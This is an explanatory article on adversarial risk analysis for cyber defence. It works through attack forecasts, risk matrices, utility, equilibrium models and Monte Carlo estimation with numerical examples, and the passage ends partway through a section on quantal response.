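# Adversarial risk analysis for cyber defence against an attacker with uncertain preferences and beliefs

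## The problem and the ideas the method uses

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a method from decision theory for choosing a defence against an intelligent opponent. It supports a Defender (by convention "she") who must choose her security measures without knowing exactly what the Attacker ("he") wants or believes. She models his decision problem, puts probabilities on the parts she cannot observe, and works out how likely he is to take each action under each defence she might adopt. Statisticians and decision analysts developed ARA in the 2000s for problems such as counterterrorism and auctions, and later applied it to cybersecurity.

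The Defender is typically a firm with a limited budget and many possible controls, such as firewalls, staff training, backups, a service that filters hostile traffic, and perhaps an insurance policy. A combination of these controls is a portfolio. Some of the threats the firm faces are accidents. As Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, a fire detector makes a fire less harmful but no less likely. Other threats are deliberate, such as a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until customers cannot reach it. The attacker can often look at the firm's defences before deciding whether to attack, so the portfolio can also change how likely an attack is.

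### Why a fixed attack rate is the wrong input

Security budgets often rest on the annualised loss expectancy. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* calculates it by multiplying the value of the asset, the share of that value that one incident would destroy, and the number of incidents expected per year. Suppose a firm's online service is worth €400,000, an attack would destroy a quarter of that value, and past experience suggests one attack every two years. The expected loss is 400,000 × 0.25 × 0.5, or €50,000 a year. A vendor offers traffic filtering at €30,000 a year that would halve the damage from any attack. Filtering would save €25,000 a year, less than its price, so by the formula the firm should decline.

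The weak point is the assumption that the attack rate stays at 0.5. Suppose the likely Attacker is a competitor who hopes to pick up customers during an outage. Once he sees the filtering, an attack is worth less to him, and the rate might fall to one in ten years. The expected loss is then €5,000, the saving is €45,000, and filtering is worth its cost. But suppose the firm also runs a second, unfiltered service, and he attacks that one instead at the old rate, doing €80,000 of damage each time. The saving is then only €10,000. These figures are invented, but in general the attack rate depends on the defence, so a rate measured under last year's defence can mislead in either direction. The firm therefore needs a separate probability for each portfolio it is considering. This is the attack forecast, written p_D(a|d), which is the probability the Defender gives to attack *a* if she adopts defence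 *d*.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued in more detail against treating attackers like earthquakes. They criticised probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for reactors and other complex systems. It multiplies the chance of an event by the chance that it does harm and by the size of the harm. Experts might rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the Attacker might learn the ranking. If he avoids the top two because the Defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, his knowledge of the forecast makes it wrong. If he has no idea what will work and copies the experts' top choice, his knowledge of the forecast makes it come true, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

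Secrecy does not remove the problem, because the Attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, he must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The Defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000. If the Attacker learns nothing more, he picks B, and heavy protection against B is best because it leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 under light protection against both. But if he can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it would not and switches to A. Heavy protection against B then leaves 180,000 expected deaths and light protection against both leaves 144,000, so light protection becomes the better defence even though the Defender's own information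 about the two plans is unchanged.

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who held that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, in terrorism as in engineering. A committee of the US National Research Council disagreed with Ezell and colleagues. According to a chapter in Abbas, Tambe and von Winterfeldt's *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, it thought event-tree probabilities problematic because terrorists adapt. Ezell and colleagues seem right that a Defender may hold a probability about an Attacker, but problems arise when she assesses it without considering her own choice of defence and what he may learn. Brown and Cox would replace the single probability with a range and guard against the worst case in it. ARA keeps the single probability and tries to derive it from a model of the Attacker.

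### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of estimating a rate. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, each divided into a few bands such as low, medium and high. An analyst places each threat in a cell, and the cell's colour (green, yellow or red) sets the threat's priority. In a 2008 talk, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, the statistician David Banks said that the first risk analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security worked in much this way. He described a small group that listed threats, scored each from 1 to 5 for ease and for destructiveness, and briefed the White House on those that scored (5,5), (5,4) or (4,5). He called the approach "crude but not foolish". In cybersecurity, Rios Insua and colleagues found that the main risk-management frameworks often rely on matrices, and Rajala (2026) writes in the master's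 thesis *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment* that small and medium-sized firms often still depend on them.

Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that the colours in a risk matrix can be a poor guide to the size of a risk. If probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, each scale is cut into thirds, and risk is probability times impact, then threats at (0.35, 0.35) and (0.66, 0.66) share the middle cell, though their risks are 0.12 and 0.44. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Redrawing the grid does not fix this, because points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, while cell borders are horizontal and vertical. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*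 (2009) explains this argument step by step. Cox proved that only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 grid meets his three consistency conditions, with green down the left column and along the bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere. Even in that scheme, a threat with probability 0.95 and impact 0.32 (risk 0.30) is green, while the one at (0.35, 0.35), with less than half the risk, is yellow. Where frequent threats tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the ratings can do worse than a random ordering. Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements inside them. A Defender facing an Attacker has a further problem that finer bands would not fix, because the matrix gives each threat a single likelihood, whatever defences she buys.

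### Utility and degrees of belief

To compare portfolios, the Defender needs a single scale for outcomes, and money is not quite adequate. For example, a firm with €1,000,000 might face a 5% chance of losing €900,000 in an attack, an expected loss of €45,000. If an insurer offers full cover for €60,000, the firm does better on average without it. Many owners would still buy the cover, because the loss would nearly ruin the firm.

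Decision theorists capture this with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the standard theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the firm's utility is the square root of the money it has left. Without insurance, its expected utility is 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 316, or about 966. With insurance, it keeps €940,000 for certain, which has a utility of about 970, so it should insure, and would do so at any premium up to about €67,000. The firm is risk-averse because the square-root curve flattens as wealth grows. A straight line would make it indifferent to risk, and a steepening curve would make it risk-seeking. The Attacker has a utility function too, but the Defender knows neither what the Attacker values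 nor how much risk he will tolerate.

The weights in the average are probabilities, which here are degrees of belief because nobody has a long record of this competitor attacking this firm from which to calculate a frequency. A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. It can apply to a one-off event, or to a fact that is already settled but unknown to that person, such as how much the Attacker would pay to avoid prosecution. The probabilities must still be consistent with one another. For example, if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

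People do not always maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) covers a famous example due to the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Maximising expected utility cannot produce both preferences, whatever the utility function. A Defender may reasonably use expected utility as a standard for her own choices, but her assumption that the Attacker also maximises it is a guess about his behaviour and may be wrong.

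### Games, Nash equilibrium and common knowledge

Game theory is the usual tool for reasoning about opponents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

A small example shows how much an equilibrium requires of the players. A firm decides whether to filter its traffic, and at the same moment a competitor decides whether to attack. Filtering costs the firm 10 and stops any attack. An attack on an unfiltered service costs the firm 50 and earns the competitor 30, while an attack on a filtered one costs the competitor 5. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the firm filters, the competitor stays away, but then the firm would rather not filter, and once it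 stops, the competitor attacks. In equilibrium both choose at random: the firm filters with probability 6/7 and the competitor attacks with probability 1/5. The firm's expected loss from not filtering is then 10, the same as the cost of filtering, and the competitor's expected gain from attacking is zero, the same as from staying away, so neither can do better by changing.

The Attacker's 1/5 comes entirely from the Defender's costs, 10 and 50, and the Defender's 6/7 comes entirely from the Attacker's gains and losses. Each must therefore know the other's payoffs and be confident that the other knows theirs. Game theorists call this common knowledge, a stronger condition than everyone knowing the same fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), students each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she alone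 knows it. If one of them announces it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Game theorists can relax the assumption that players know each other's payoffs and beliefs. Following John Harsanyi, they give each player a private type, which fixes that player's payoffs and beliefs, and look for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each type of each player does as well as possible given the others' strategies. But the distribution of types must itself be common knowledge. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, found this unrealistic for terrorism, since the players would have to disclose their true beliefs about each other while trying to conceal them. The same objection applies to a firm and a criminal group. Game theorists can answer some of these criticisms, and Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial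 Risk Analysis (Overview)*, grant that none of the standard ones is decisive.

### Where the method came from

The alternative is to treat the opponent's action as uncertain, assign probabilities to the possible actions, and maximise expected utility. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, worked out the implications for game theory, and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa took a similar approach in the same year. Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that this approach ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

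After the attacks of September 2001 the idea found a use. Banks's 2008 talk includes a desk exercise on smallpox, which the US government feared terrorists might release. Analysts at the Food and Drug Administration compared four defences, using a separate set of attack probabilities for each:

| Defence | No attack | Minor attack | Major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile vaccine | 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
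| Also increase biosurveillance | 0.96 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Also inoculate first responders | 0.96 | 0.039 | 0.001 |
| Inoculate nearly everyone | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

The costs were also uncertain, so the analysis used 100 random versions of the cost table. Stockpiling had the lowest expected cost in 99 of them. With a more pessimistic set of probabilities, including a 30% chance of some attack under stockpiling alone, stockpiling had the lowest expected cost only 15 times, while inoculating first responders did so 40 times. The recommendation therefore depended on the forecast, which was a judgement made without input from intelligence analysts.

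The forecast still needed a firmer basis than a direct guess. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema had proposed estimating the Attacker's utilities and probabilities as single numbers and making the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility for him. Rios and Rios Insua object that an Attacker who maximises expected utility would always choose the best option. In ARA, the Attacker's choice is random only because the Defender does not know his utilities and beliefs.

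*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) set out the general framework, after most of the work was done in 2006 and 2007 during a programme on risk at the Statistical and Applied Mathematical Sciences Institute in the United States. The paper is often taken as the start of the field, although its abstract has the phrase "sometimes called adversarial risk analysis" and Banks had used the name in a talk a year earlier. The paper's main application was to auctions. Rios and Rios Insua worked through the standard counterterrorism models in 2012. Banks, Rios and Rios Insua then published the book *Adversarial risk analysis* (2015), which won the International Society for Bayesian Analysis's De Groot Prize. An early step into cybersecurity was *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* (2014), which models an offshore rig whose operator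 chooses protection, forensics and insurance before a criminal group decides whether to attack the drilling controls. The 2019 framework of Rios Insua and colleagues extended the approach to whole portfolios with insurance. In July 2026, Rajala still described the use of adversarial risk analysis in cybersecurity as limited.

### The method in three steps

The Defender first models the Attacker's decision problem as she thinks he sees it, including his options, their possible consequences, and what he would gain or lose. Where she does not know his preferences, she puts a probability distribution over his possible utility functions (a random utility), and where she does not know his beliefs, she puts one over his possible beliefs (a random probability). For each of her possible defences, she draws a utility function and a set of beliefs from these distributions and finds the best attack for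 an Attacker with them. She repeats this thousands of times, and her forecast of an attack is the share of draws in which it is his best choice. If launching the attack is best in 300 draws out of 1,000 when the service has no defence, and in 40 out of 1,000 when it has filtering, her forecasts are 0.30 and 0.04. She then computes the expected utility of each defence using its forecast and adopts the defence with the highest.

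Banks and colleagues explain that the three kinds of uncertainty in this calculation need different treatment. The first is chance, such as how long an outage lasts, which would affect the outcome even if the Defender knew exactly what both sides would do. Ordinary risk analysis covers this kind, often with data. The second is her uncertainty about the Attacker's utilities, beliefs and resources, which she represents in the distributions she draws from. The third is her uncertainty about how he decides, since he may be looking for an equilibrium, following a rule of thumb, or acting more or less at random. In the simplest version of ARA she assumes that he maximises expected utility, and the calculation leaves out any doubt she has about that assumption.

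## The smallest complete calculation

The method is easiest to follow in the Defend-Attack model, which has one Defender and one Attacker who each make one decision. The Defender chooses a defence, the Attacker sees it and decides whether to attack, and chance determines whether the attack works. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) gives a version small enough to solve by hand. The Defender has one information asset and chooses whether to defend it. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 if the asset is undefended and 0.2 if it is defended. Attacking costs the Attacker 100, and a successful attack pays him 200. Defending costs the Defender 100, and a breach costs her 200.

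Wang and Neil treat these amounts as utilities. A reader can also think of them as thousands of euros, in which case both parties are risk-neutral, because the calculation only adds gains and subtracts costs.

### If the Defender knew what the Attacker wanted

Write *d* for a defence, *a* for an attack and *s* for an outcome, here success or failure. The Attacker has a utility u_A(d, a, s) for each combination of the three, and a belief p_A(s|d, a) about how likely each outcome is once both have moved. His expected utility for a pair (d, a) is

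ψ_A(d, a) = Σ_s u_A(d, a, s) p_A(s|d, a)

where ψ is the Greek letter psi and Σ_s means "add up over the outcomes". Attacking the undefended asset is worth 0.8 × 200 − 100 = 60 to him, attacking the defended one is worth 0.2 × 200 − 100 = −60, and staying away is worth 0. His best attack against defence *d*, written a*(d), is the one with the highest ψ_A(d, a). He therefore attacks the asset if she leaves it undefended and stays away if she defends it.

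The Defender's expected utility ψ_D(d, a) has the same form, with her own utility u_D and beliefs p_D. If she leaves the asset undefended, he attacks and she expects to lose 0.8 × 200 = 160. If she defends it, he stays away and she loses only the 100 she spent. She should defend, because that gives her an expected utility of −100 rather than −160. Most of this advantage comes from deterrence, since if he attacked the defended asset anyway, she would expect to lose 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 140, only 20 less than with no defence.

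This procedure is backward induction, which starts from the last move and works back to the first. It is the standard game-theoretic solution when the Defender knows u_A and p_A. Banks and colleagues point out that the Attacker does not need to know her utilities or beliefs, because he sees what she has done. So in this model, the common knowledge assumption only requires the Defender to know the Attacker's utilities and beliefs.

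### Replacing the known inputs with distributions

Usually she does not know u_A and p_A, so she replaces them with a random utility U_A and a random probability P_A. (A later section covers where these distributions come from.) Each draw from them describes one Attacker she might be facing. His expected utility is now uncertain to her as well:

Ψ_A(d, a) = Σ_s U_A(d, a, s) P_A(s|d, a)

So is his best attack, A*(d), the *a* with the highest Ψ_A(d, a). The attack forecast is the probability that a particular attack is his best:

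p_D(a|d) = P(A*(d) = a)

The Defender then averages her expected utility over the forecast, and chooses the defence with the highest result:

ψ_D(d) = Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) p_D(a|d)

Gil and Parra-Arnau (2019), in *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, give the same derivation for attacks that either succeed or fail. They note that if the Defender knew the Attacker's utilities and probabilities, the forecast would assign probability 1 to a single attack for each defence. Backward induction with known inputs is therefore a special case of the formulas above.

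Wang and Neil's example uses fixed values. The extension below, which is not in their paper, keeps all their figures except the Attacker's gain from a successful attack. The Defender now thinks this gain could be anything from 0 to 400, with every value equally likely, so the average is still 200.

An Attacker with gain G attacks the undefended asset if 0.8 × G is more than his cost of 100, which means a gain above 125. That covers 275 out of 400 in the range, so the forecast probability of attack is 0.6875. He attacks the defended asset only if 0.2 × G is more than 100, which requires a gain above 500. The Defender considers that impossible, so the forecast there is 0. Her expected loss is 0.6875 × 160 = 110 if she leaves the asset undefended and 100 if she defends it. She should still defend, but doing so now lowers her expected loss by 10 instead of 60.

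Now suppose that the defence costs 120. If the Attacker's gain is fixed at 200, the Defender should buy it, since defending gives her −120 and not defending gives −160. If his gain is uncertain, she should not buy it, since defending still gives −120 but not defending gives −110. His average gain and every other number are the same in both models. The fixed-value model treats an attack on the undefended asset as certain because the average Attacker would attack, but nearly a third of the Attackers she considers possible would not attack.

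### Whose uncertainty it is

The range from 0 to 400 describes the Defender's uncertainty about the Attacker's gain, and the calculation assumes that the Attacker knows this gain himself. If he were as unsure as she is, perhaps because he had not yet found a buyer for the data, he would judge the attack by its average gain of 200 and value it at 60. He would then certainly attack the undefended asset, and her forecast probability of an attack would return to 1.

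For each uncertain quantity, the Defender has to ask whether the Attacker knows it when he decides. If he does not (for example, whether the attack will succeed), she averages over it in his expected utility before finding his best choice. If he knows it and she does not, she draws values for it from a distribution and finds his best choice separately for each draw.

Averaging over the distributions before finding the Attacker's best choice can turn an adversarial risk analysis back into a fixed-value model. Wang and Neil's first example has nothing to average, because its formulas use a single u_A and a single p_A. Their larger example, in which a competitor may flood a firm's website, has distributions for quantities such as the strength of the traffic and the length of an outage. But their algorithm averages over all of them before it picks the Attacker's best choice, so it predicts a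 single action, a 30-day campaign, against the defence it recommends.

Wang and Neil correctly say that their solution need not be a Nash equilibrium, because it rests on the Defender's predictions of the Attacker's utilities and probabilities, not on the real ones. But each prediction is a single value, so the calculation is backward induction with the Defender's best guesses filled in. A method can therefore be called "adversarial risk analysis" without randomising anything about the Attacker. To represent uncertainty about him, it needs a distribution over his utilities or beliefs, and a best attack calculated for each draw.

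### Adding uncertainty about his beliefs

The extension so far has a random utility but no random probability, since the Attacker shares the Defender's estimates of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose instead the Defender thinks he may put his chance of success anywhere from 0.6 to 1 on the undefended asset and from 0 to 0.4 on the defended one, with all values equally likely and independent of his gain. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.2.

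The forecast for the undefended asset hardly changes, from 0.688 to 0.681. For the defended asset it rises from 0 to 0.081, because some possible Attackers now stand to gain a lot and also overestimate their chances. For instance, an Attacker who would gain 350 and thinks he has a 35% chance of success expects to gain 122.5, which is more than the attempt costs him.

The Defender does not share his optimism. She uses his beliefs to forecast whether he attacks and her own to calculate her expected loss if he does, which is 0.2 × 200 = 40 when the asset is defended. Her overall expected loss is about 100 + 0.081 × 40 = 103 if she defends and 0.681 × 160 = 109 if she does not, so defending is better by about 6.

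### The Monte Carlo loop

With one asset and simple distributions, a few lines of algebra give the forecast. Most real problems have more attacks, more outcomes and more uncertain inputs, and then simulation is easier. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, sets out the simulation step by step for this order of moves. In pseudocode, with K draws for each defence:

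```
for each defence d:
    set count(a) = 0 for every attack a
    repeat K times:
        draw a utility function u_A and beliefs p_A for the Attacker
        for each attack a:
            value(a) = sum over s of u_A(d, a, s) × p_A(s | d, a)
        add 1 to count(a) for the attack with the highest value
    p_D(a | d) = count(a) / K for every attack a
    score(d) = sum over a of p_D(a | d) ×
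               [sum over s of u_D(d, a, s) × p_D(s | d, a)]
choose the defence with the highest score
```

Here are five draws for the one-asset problem, with the gain uncertain and his beliefs fixed at 0.8 and 0.2:

| Gain drawn | Value of attacking undefended asset | Value of attacking defended asset | Best choice if undefended | Best choice if defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 148 | −38 | Attack | Stay away |
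| 90 | −28 | −82 | Stay away | Stay away |
| 205 | 64 | −59 | Attack | Stay away |
| 380 | 204 | −24 | Attack | Stay away |
| 120 | −4 | −76 | Stay away | Stay away |

Attacking the undefended asset is best in three draws out of five, so the estimated probability of attack is 0.6. The Defender's estimated loss without defence is 0.6 × 160 = 96, which is less than the 100 that defence costs, so the loop selects no defence. This is the wrong choice, because the exact loss without defence is 110.

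The pseudocode adds up the outcomes exactly, which works when there are only a few. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) covers the general case, in which an outcome might be the number of hours a service is down. It estimates the Attacker's expected utility for each attack from a further batch of random outcomes inside the loop. To estimate the Defender's expected utility, *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) draws an attack from the forecast, draws an outcome from her beliefs given that attack, records her utility, and averages over many repetitions. Both methods add random error, so exact sums are better where practical.

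Joshi and colleagues also deal with attacks that vary continuously, such as the amount of effort the Attacker puts in. Hardly any two draws then give exactly the same best attack, so counting exact matches is useless. They instead record the share of draws in which the best attack is at or below a given level, and repeat this for as many levels as the Defender needs. Their version assumes simultaneous moves, so each draw must also include the Attacker's beliefs about what the Defender will do. In the Defend-Attack model he sees her defence, so the draws don't need those beliefs.

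The calculation needs a rule for ties. If the Attacker's gain were known to be 125, he would be indifferent between attacking the undefended asset and staying away, since both would be worth 0 to him. The Defender's expected loss without defence could then be anything from 0 to 160, depending on what the Attacker does when indifferent. In a later example, Wang and Neil split the probability equally among tied attacks. Doing so here would give a loss of 80 and a recommendation not to pay 100 for defence. If the Attacker instead always attacked when indifferent, the recommendation would reverse. Ekin and colleagues note that ties also affect simulation, because when several attacks are equally good, the estimate of the Attacker's best expected utility still converges but the estimate of which attack is best may not. Putting a continuous distribution on the gain removes the exact tie in this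 example, because a gain of precisely 125 then has probability zero.

### How many draws are enough

The error in an estimated forecast is easy to calculate. Treat each draw as a 1 if the attack in question is best and a 0 if it is not. If the true forecast is p, a single draw has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The estimate is the average of K independent draws, so its variance is p(1 − p)/K, and its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

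√(p(1 − p)/K)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *3.4 Error Estimates for the Monte Carlo Method* gives the same formula and states that, with many draws, the estimate is normally distributed around the true value, so about 95% of estimates lie within two standard errors of it.

For the undefended asset, with p = 0.6875, the standard error is 0.046 for 100 draws, 0.015 for 1,000 and 0.005 for 10,000. It falls with the square root of K, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the draws. Gil and Parra-Arnau used 10,000 draws for each defence in their study of a security agency that monitors websites for terrorist suspects. In one scenario, they forecast a probability of 0.91 that a suspect would use the sites even if the agency installed automatic detection. The standard error of that forecast is about 0.003.

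Whether a forecast error matters depends on how close the options' expected losses are. The Defender's expected loss without defence is 160 times the forecast, so an error of 0.015 in the forecast changes the loss by about 2.3. When defence costs 100, she should buy it if the forecast is above 0.625. With 100 draws, the estimate falls below that threshold about 9% of the time, which would lead her to wrongly reject defence. With 1,000 draws, this almost never happens. If defence cost 108, the true difference between the options would be only 2, and she would need about 5,500 draws for that difference to equal two standard errors. She might reasonably use fewer, since choosing wrongly would raise her expected loss by only 2.

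The standard error formula is misleading when no draw contains an attack. In the case study by Rios Insua and colleagues, not attacking was the competitor's best choice in all 1,000 draws once the firm had the largest traffic-filtering plan, so their estimated probability of an attack under that plan is 0, and the formula gives a standard error of 0. If the true probability were 0.003, 1,000 draws would still contain no attack about 5% of the time. An error of that size makes little difference when an attack would do moderate damage, but it could matter when one successful attack would ruin the firm.

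The standard error measures only the noise from using a limited number of draws. A million draws from a poorly chosen distribution of gains would give a very precise forecast for an Attacker unlike the real one. Faster algorithms matter once there are thousands of possible defences, but they do not correct a poorly chosen distribution.

### How the shape of the distribution changes the advice

The one-asset problem shows how much the value of defence depends on the Defender's probability distribution for the Attacker's gain. The table compares four such distributions, all with a mean of 200. The last column gives the highest price at which defence is worth buying, which is the Defender's expected loss from breaches without defence minus her expected loss from breaches with it.

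| Her view of his gain | Forecast if undefended | Forecast if defended | Most she should pay for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 200 | 1 | 0 | 160 |
| Anywhere from 100 to 300 | 0.875 | 0 | 140 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 400 | 0.6875 | 0 | 110 |
| 100 with probability 0.9, or 1,100 with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 |

In the first three rows, the value of defence falls as she becomes less sure. If defence costs 120, she should defend when the range, centred on 200, is narrower than 50 to 350, and should not when it is wider. In the last row, there is a nine in ten chance that the Attacker has too little to gain to attack, and otherwise he has so much to gain that defence does not deter him. Defence then reduces her expected loss only from 16 to 4, by making the rare attack less likely to succeed.

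The Defender's own attitude to risk also matters. At a price of 120 and with a gain anywhere from 0 to 400, leaving the asset undefended means a 55% chance of losing 200 and a 45% chance of losing nothing. The average loss is 110, which is less than the price, so a Defender who is indifferent to risk declines the defence. But a firm with 300 in total and the square-root utility of the earlier insurance example has an expected utility of 13.42 with the defence and 13.29 without it, so it should buy.

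Uncertainty about the Attacker is not always a reason for less protection. Ekin and colleagues give an example in which a firm chooses among ten security protocols, numbered from 0 (no extra protection) to 9 (the safest). Each level costs €50,000 more than the one below it, and an attack's chance of success falls from 50% at level 0 to 5% at level 8 and 1% at level 9. A successful attack destroys a business worth €7 million. The Attacker pays €30,000 to attack, gains €2 million if he succeeds, and loses a further €500,000 if he fails. He is also risk-seeking, to a degree set by a coefficient e in his utility function.

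When Ekin and colleagues fix e at 1 and let the Attacker share the firm's estimates of success, he attacks at every level up to 7 but not at 8 or 9. The firm's best choice is then level 8, the cheapest one that deters him. When they instead draw e at random between 0 and 2, and draw his beliefs about success from distributions centred on the firm's own, the best choice becomes level 9. Level 8 only narrowly deters the fixed Attacker, whose expected utility is 0.92 from attacking and 1 from staying away. By the same formula, an Attacker who shared the firm's estimates would attack at level 8 if his e were above about 1.15, as it would be in roughly two-fifths of the draws.

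Randomising the Attacker had the opposite effect on Wang and Neil's asset. Unless there is a tie, a fixed-value model forecasts an attack with probability 1 or 0, so uncertainty can only lower a forecast of 1 or raise a forecast of 0. The forecast for the undefended asset fell from 1, which made defence less valuable, and the forecast for level 8 rose from 0, which made that level less attractive. Ekin and colleagues also solved the fixed-value model for 10,000 slightly different versions of the Attacker. Level 8 was best in only 25% of them, while level 9 was best in 42% and level 7 in 16%.

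In the one-asset problem, the Defender can forecast the Attacker's choice without knowing his whole utility function. If he shares her estimates of success, he attacks the undefended asset when his gain is more than 1.25 times his cost, and the defended one when it is more than 5 times his cost. She therefore needs to judge only how likely his gain is to exceed each threshold. The fixed-value model relies on his average gain, which does not determine either probability.

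## Choosing between an attack forecast and an equilibrium model

ARA is one of several methods for choosing a defence against an opponent who reacts to it. The others are much more common in cybersecurity research. The methods differ mainly in what the Defender has to know about the Attacker before she can calculate a defence.

A small invented example illustrates the differences. A firm has one team of analysts, who can watch either its customer database or its web shop each day. The Attacker can attack only one system. If the analysts are watching it, the attack fails and neither side loses anything. Otherwise the attack succeeds, and the firm loses 100 if the target is the database and 60 if it is the shop. The Defender thinks there is a 70% chance that the Attacker is a data thief, who would gain 40 from the database and 10 from the shop, and a 30% chance that he is a vandal, who would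 gain 10 from either.

### Planning for the worst case

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, choose a defence without giving any probabilities to the Attacker's actions. In their Defender-Attacker-Defender model, the Defender protects some of her assets, the Attacker destroys some of the others, and she then runs what is left of the system as cheaply as she can. She solves

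min_w max_x min_y c·y

where *w* is the set of assets she protects, *x* is the set he destroys, *y* is the way she runs the damaged system, and c·y is the cost of running it, including penalties for demand she cannot meet. She needs a working model of her own system, a budget, and a limit on how many assets he can destroy at once. The solution is a set of assets to protect and the most damage he could then do.

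The calculation assumes that the Attacker understands the system perfectly and wants to do as much damage as possible. Brown and colleagues call these assumptions "strong but prudent", because an Attacker who knows less or makes mistakes cannot do more damage than the model predicts.

The model was tested on a standard electricity grid with 69 power lines, where the Attacker can cut four lines and the Defender can protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack costs $915,023 an hour. The best plan reduces the worst case to $421,028 an hour and protects only two of the four lines cut in that attack. A natural rule of thumb is to protect all four and use the other four protections as well as possible, but this reduces the worst case only to $538,192. It does worse because it prepares for the attack that would come if there were no defence, and the Attacker chooses a different one once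 he sees the defence.

The firm with two systems can lose at most 60 if its team always watches the database, but up to 100 if the team always watches the shop. To limit the worst-case loss, the team should watch the database. This calculation doesn't use the Attacker's gains or the chance that he is a thief. Brown and colleagues see that as a strength because they think civilian planners have little experience in judging which attacks are likely and should plan for what is possible.

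But the Defender still has to judge the Attacker to set the limit on his resources. Brown and colleagues doubt that terrorists could hit more than ten electrical substations in a region at once, and suggest ten as a suitably conservative limit. The predicted damage is only an upper bound for the chosen plan, and another plan might do better against the Attacker the firm probably faces.

### Known Attackers and Attackers with types

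The Defend-Attack model with known payoffs is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. Security games are Stackelberg games with many targets and few guards. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) gives a simple definition in which the Defender can cover some of a list of targets, the Attacker picks one target, and each side's utility depends on which target he picks and whether she covered it.

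The Defender in these games usually commits to a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities over her possible assignments. For example, the firm's team might watch the database each day with probability 0.75 and the shop otherwise. The thief might learn these probabilities, perhaps by probing the systems for a few weeks, without learning where the team is today. An attack on the database is then worth 0.25 × 40 = 10 to him and an attack on the shop is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so he attacks the database.

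In the Bayesian games that Harsanyi introduced in 1967, the Defender faces several possible types of Attacker, such as a thief or a vandal. A type is written τ, and the prior is the commonly known distribution over types. The Defender can also have types if the Attacker is unsure about her. A strategy gives an action for each type, so a Bayes-Nash equilibrium specifies what every type of both players would do, although the Defender only needs to know what she should do herself.

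These models can be hard to compute, depending on the kind of game. Conitzer explains that for an ordinary two-player game with every strategy listed, there are fast algorithms for finding the best mixed strategy to commit to, but nobody has found one for finding a Nash equilibrium. The reverse seems to hold in Bayesian security games. He and his colleagues proved that finding the best commitment in these games is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all cases. Their algorithm for finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium seems fast, but they have not been able to prove that it always is.

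Another difficulty with equilibrium models, raised by Banks and colleagues, is that a game may have several equilibria. If the Defender plays her part of one and the Attacker plays his part of another, the result may not be an equilibrium. This seems less of a problem for security games. Conitzer cites a 2026 result by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra that, in generic security games, any such combination is itself an equilibrium.

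### Noisy Attackers and uncertain damage

The models so far assume that the Attacker always takes his best option. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) sets out some standard ways to relax this. One is quantal response, in which better options are more likely but not certain. In the usual formula, the probability of an attack *a* that is worth v(a) to the Attacker is

exp(λ v(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ v(b))

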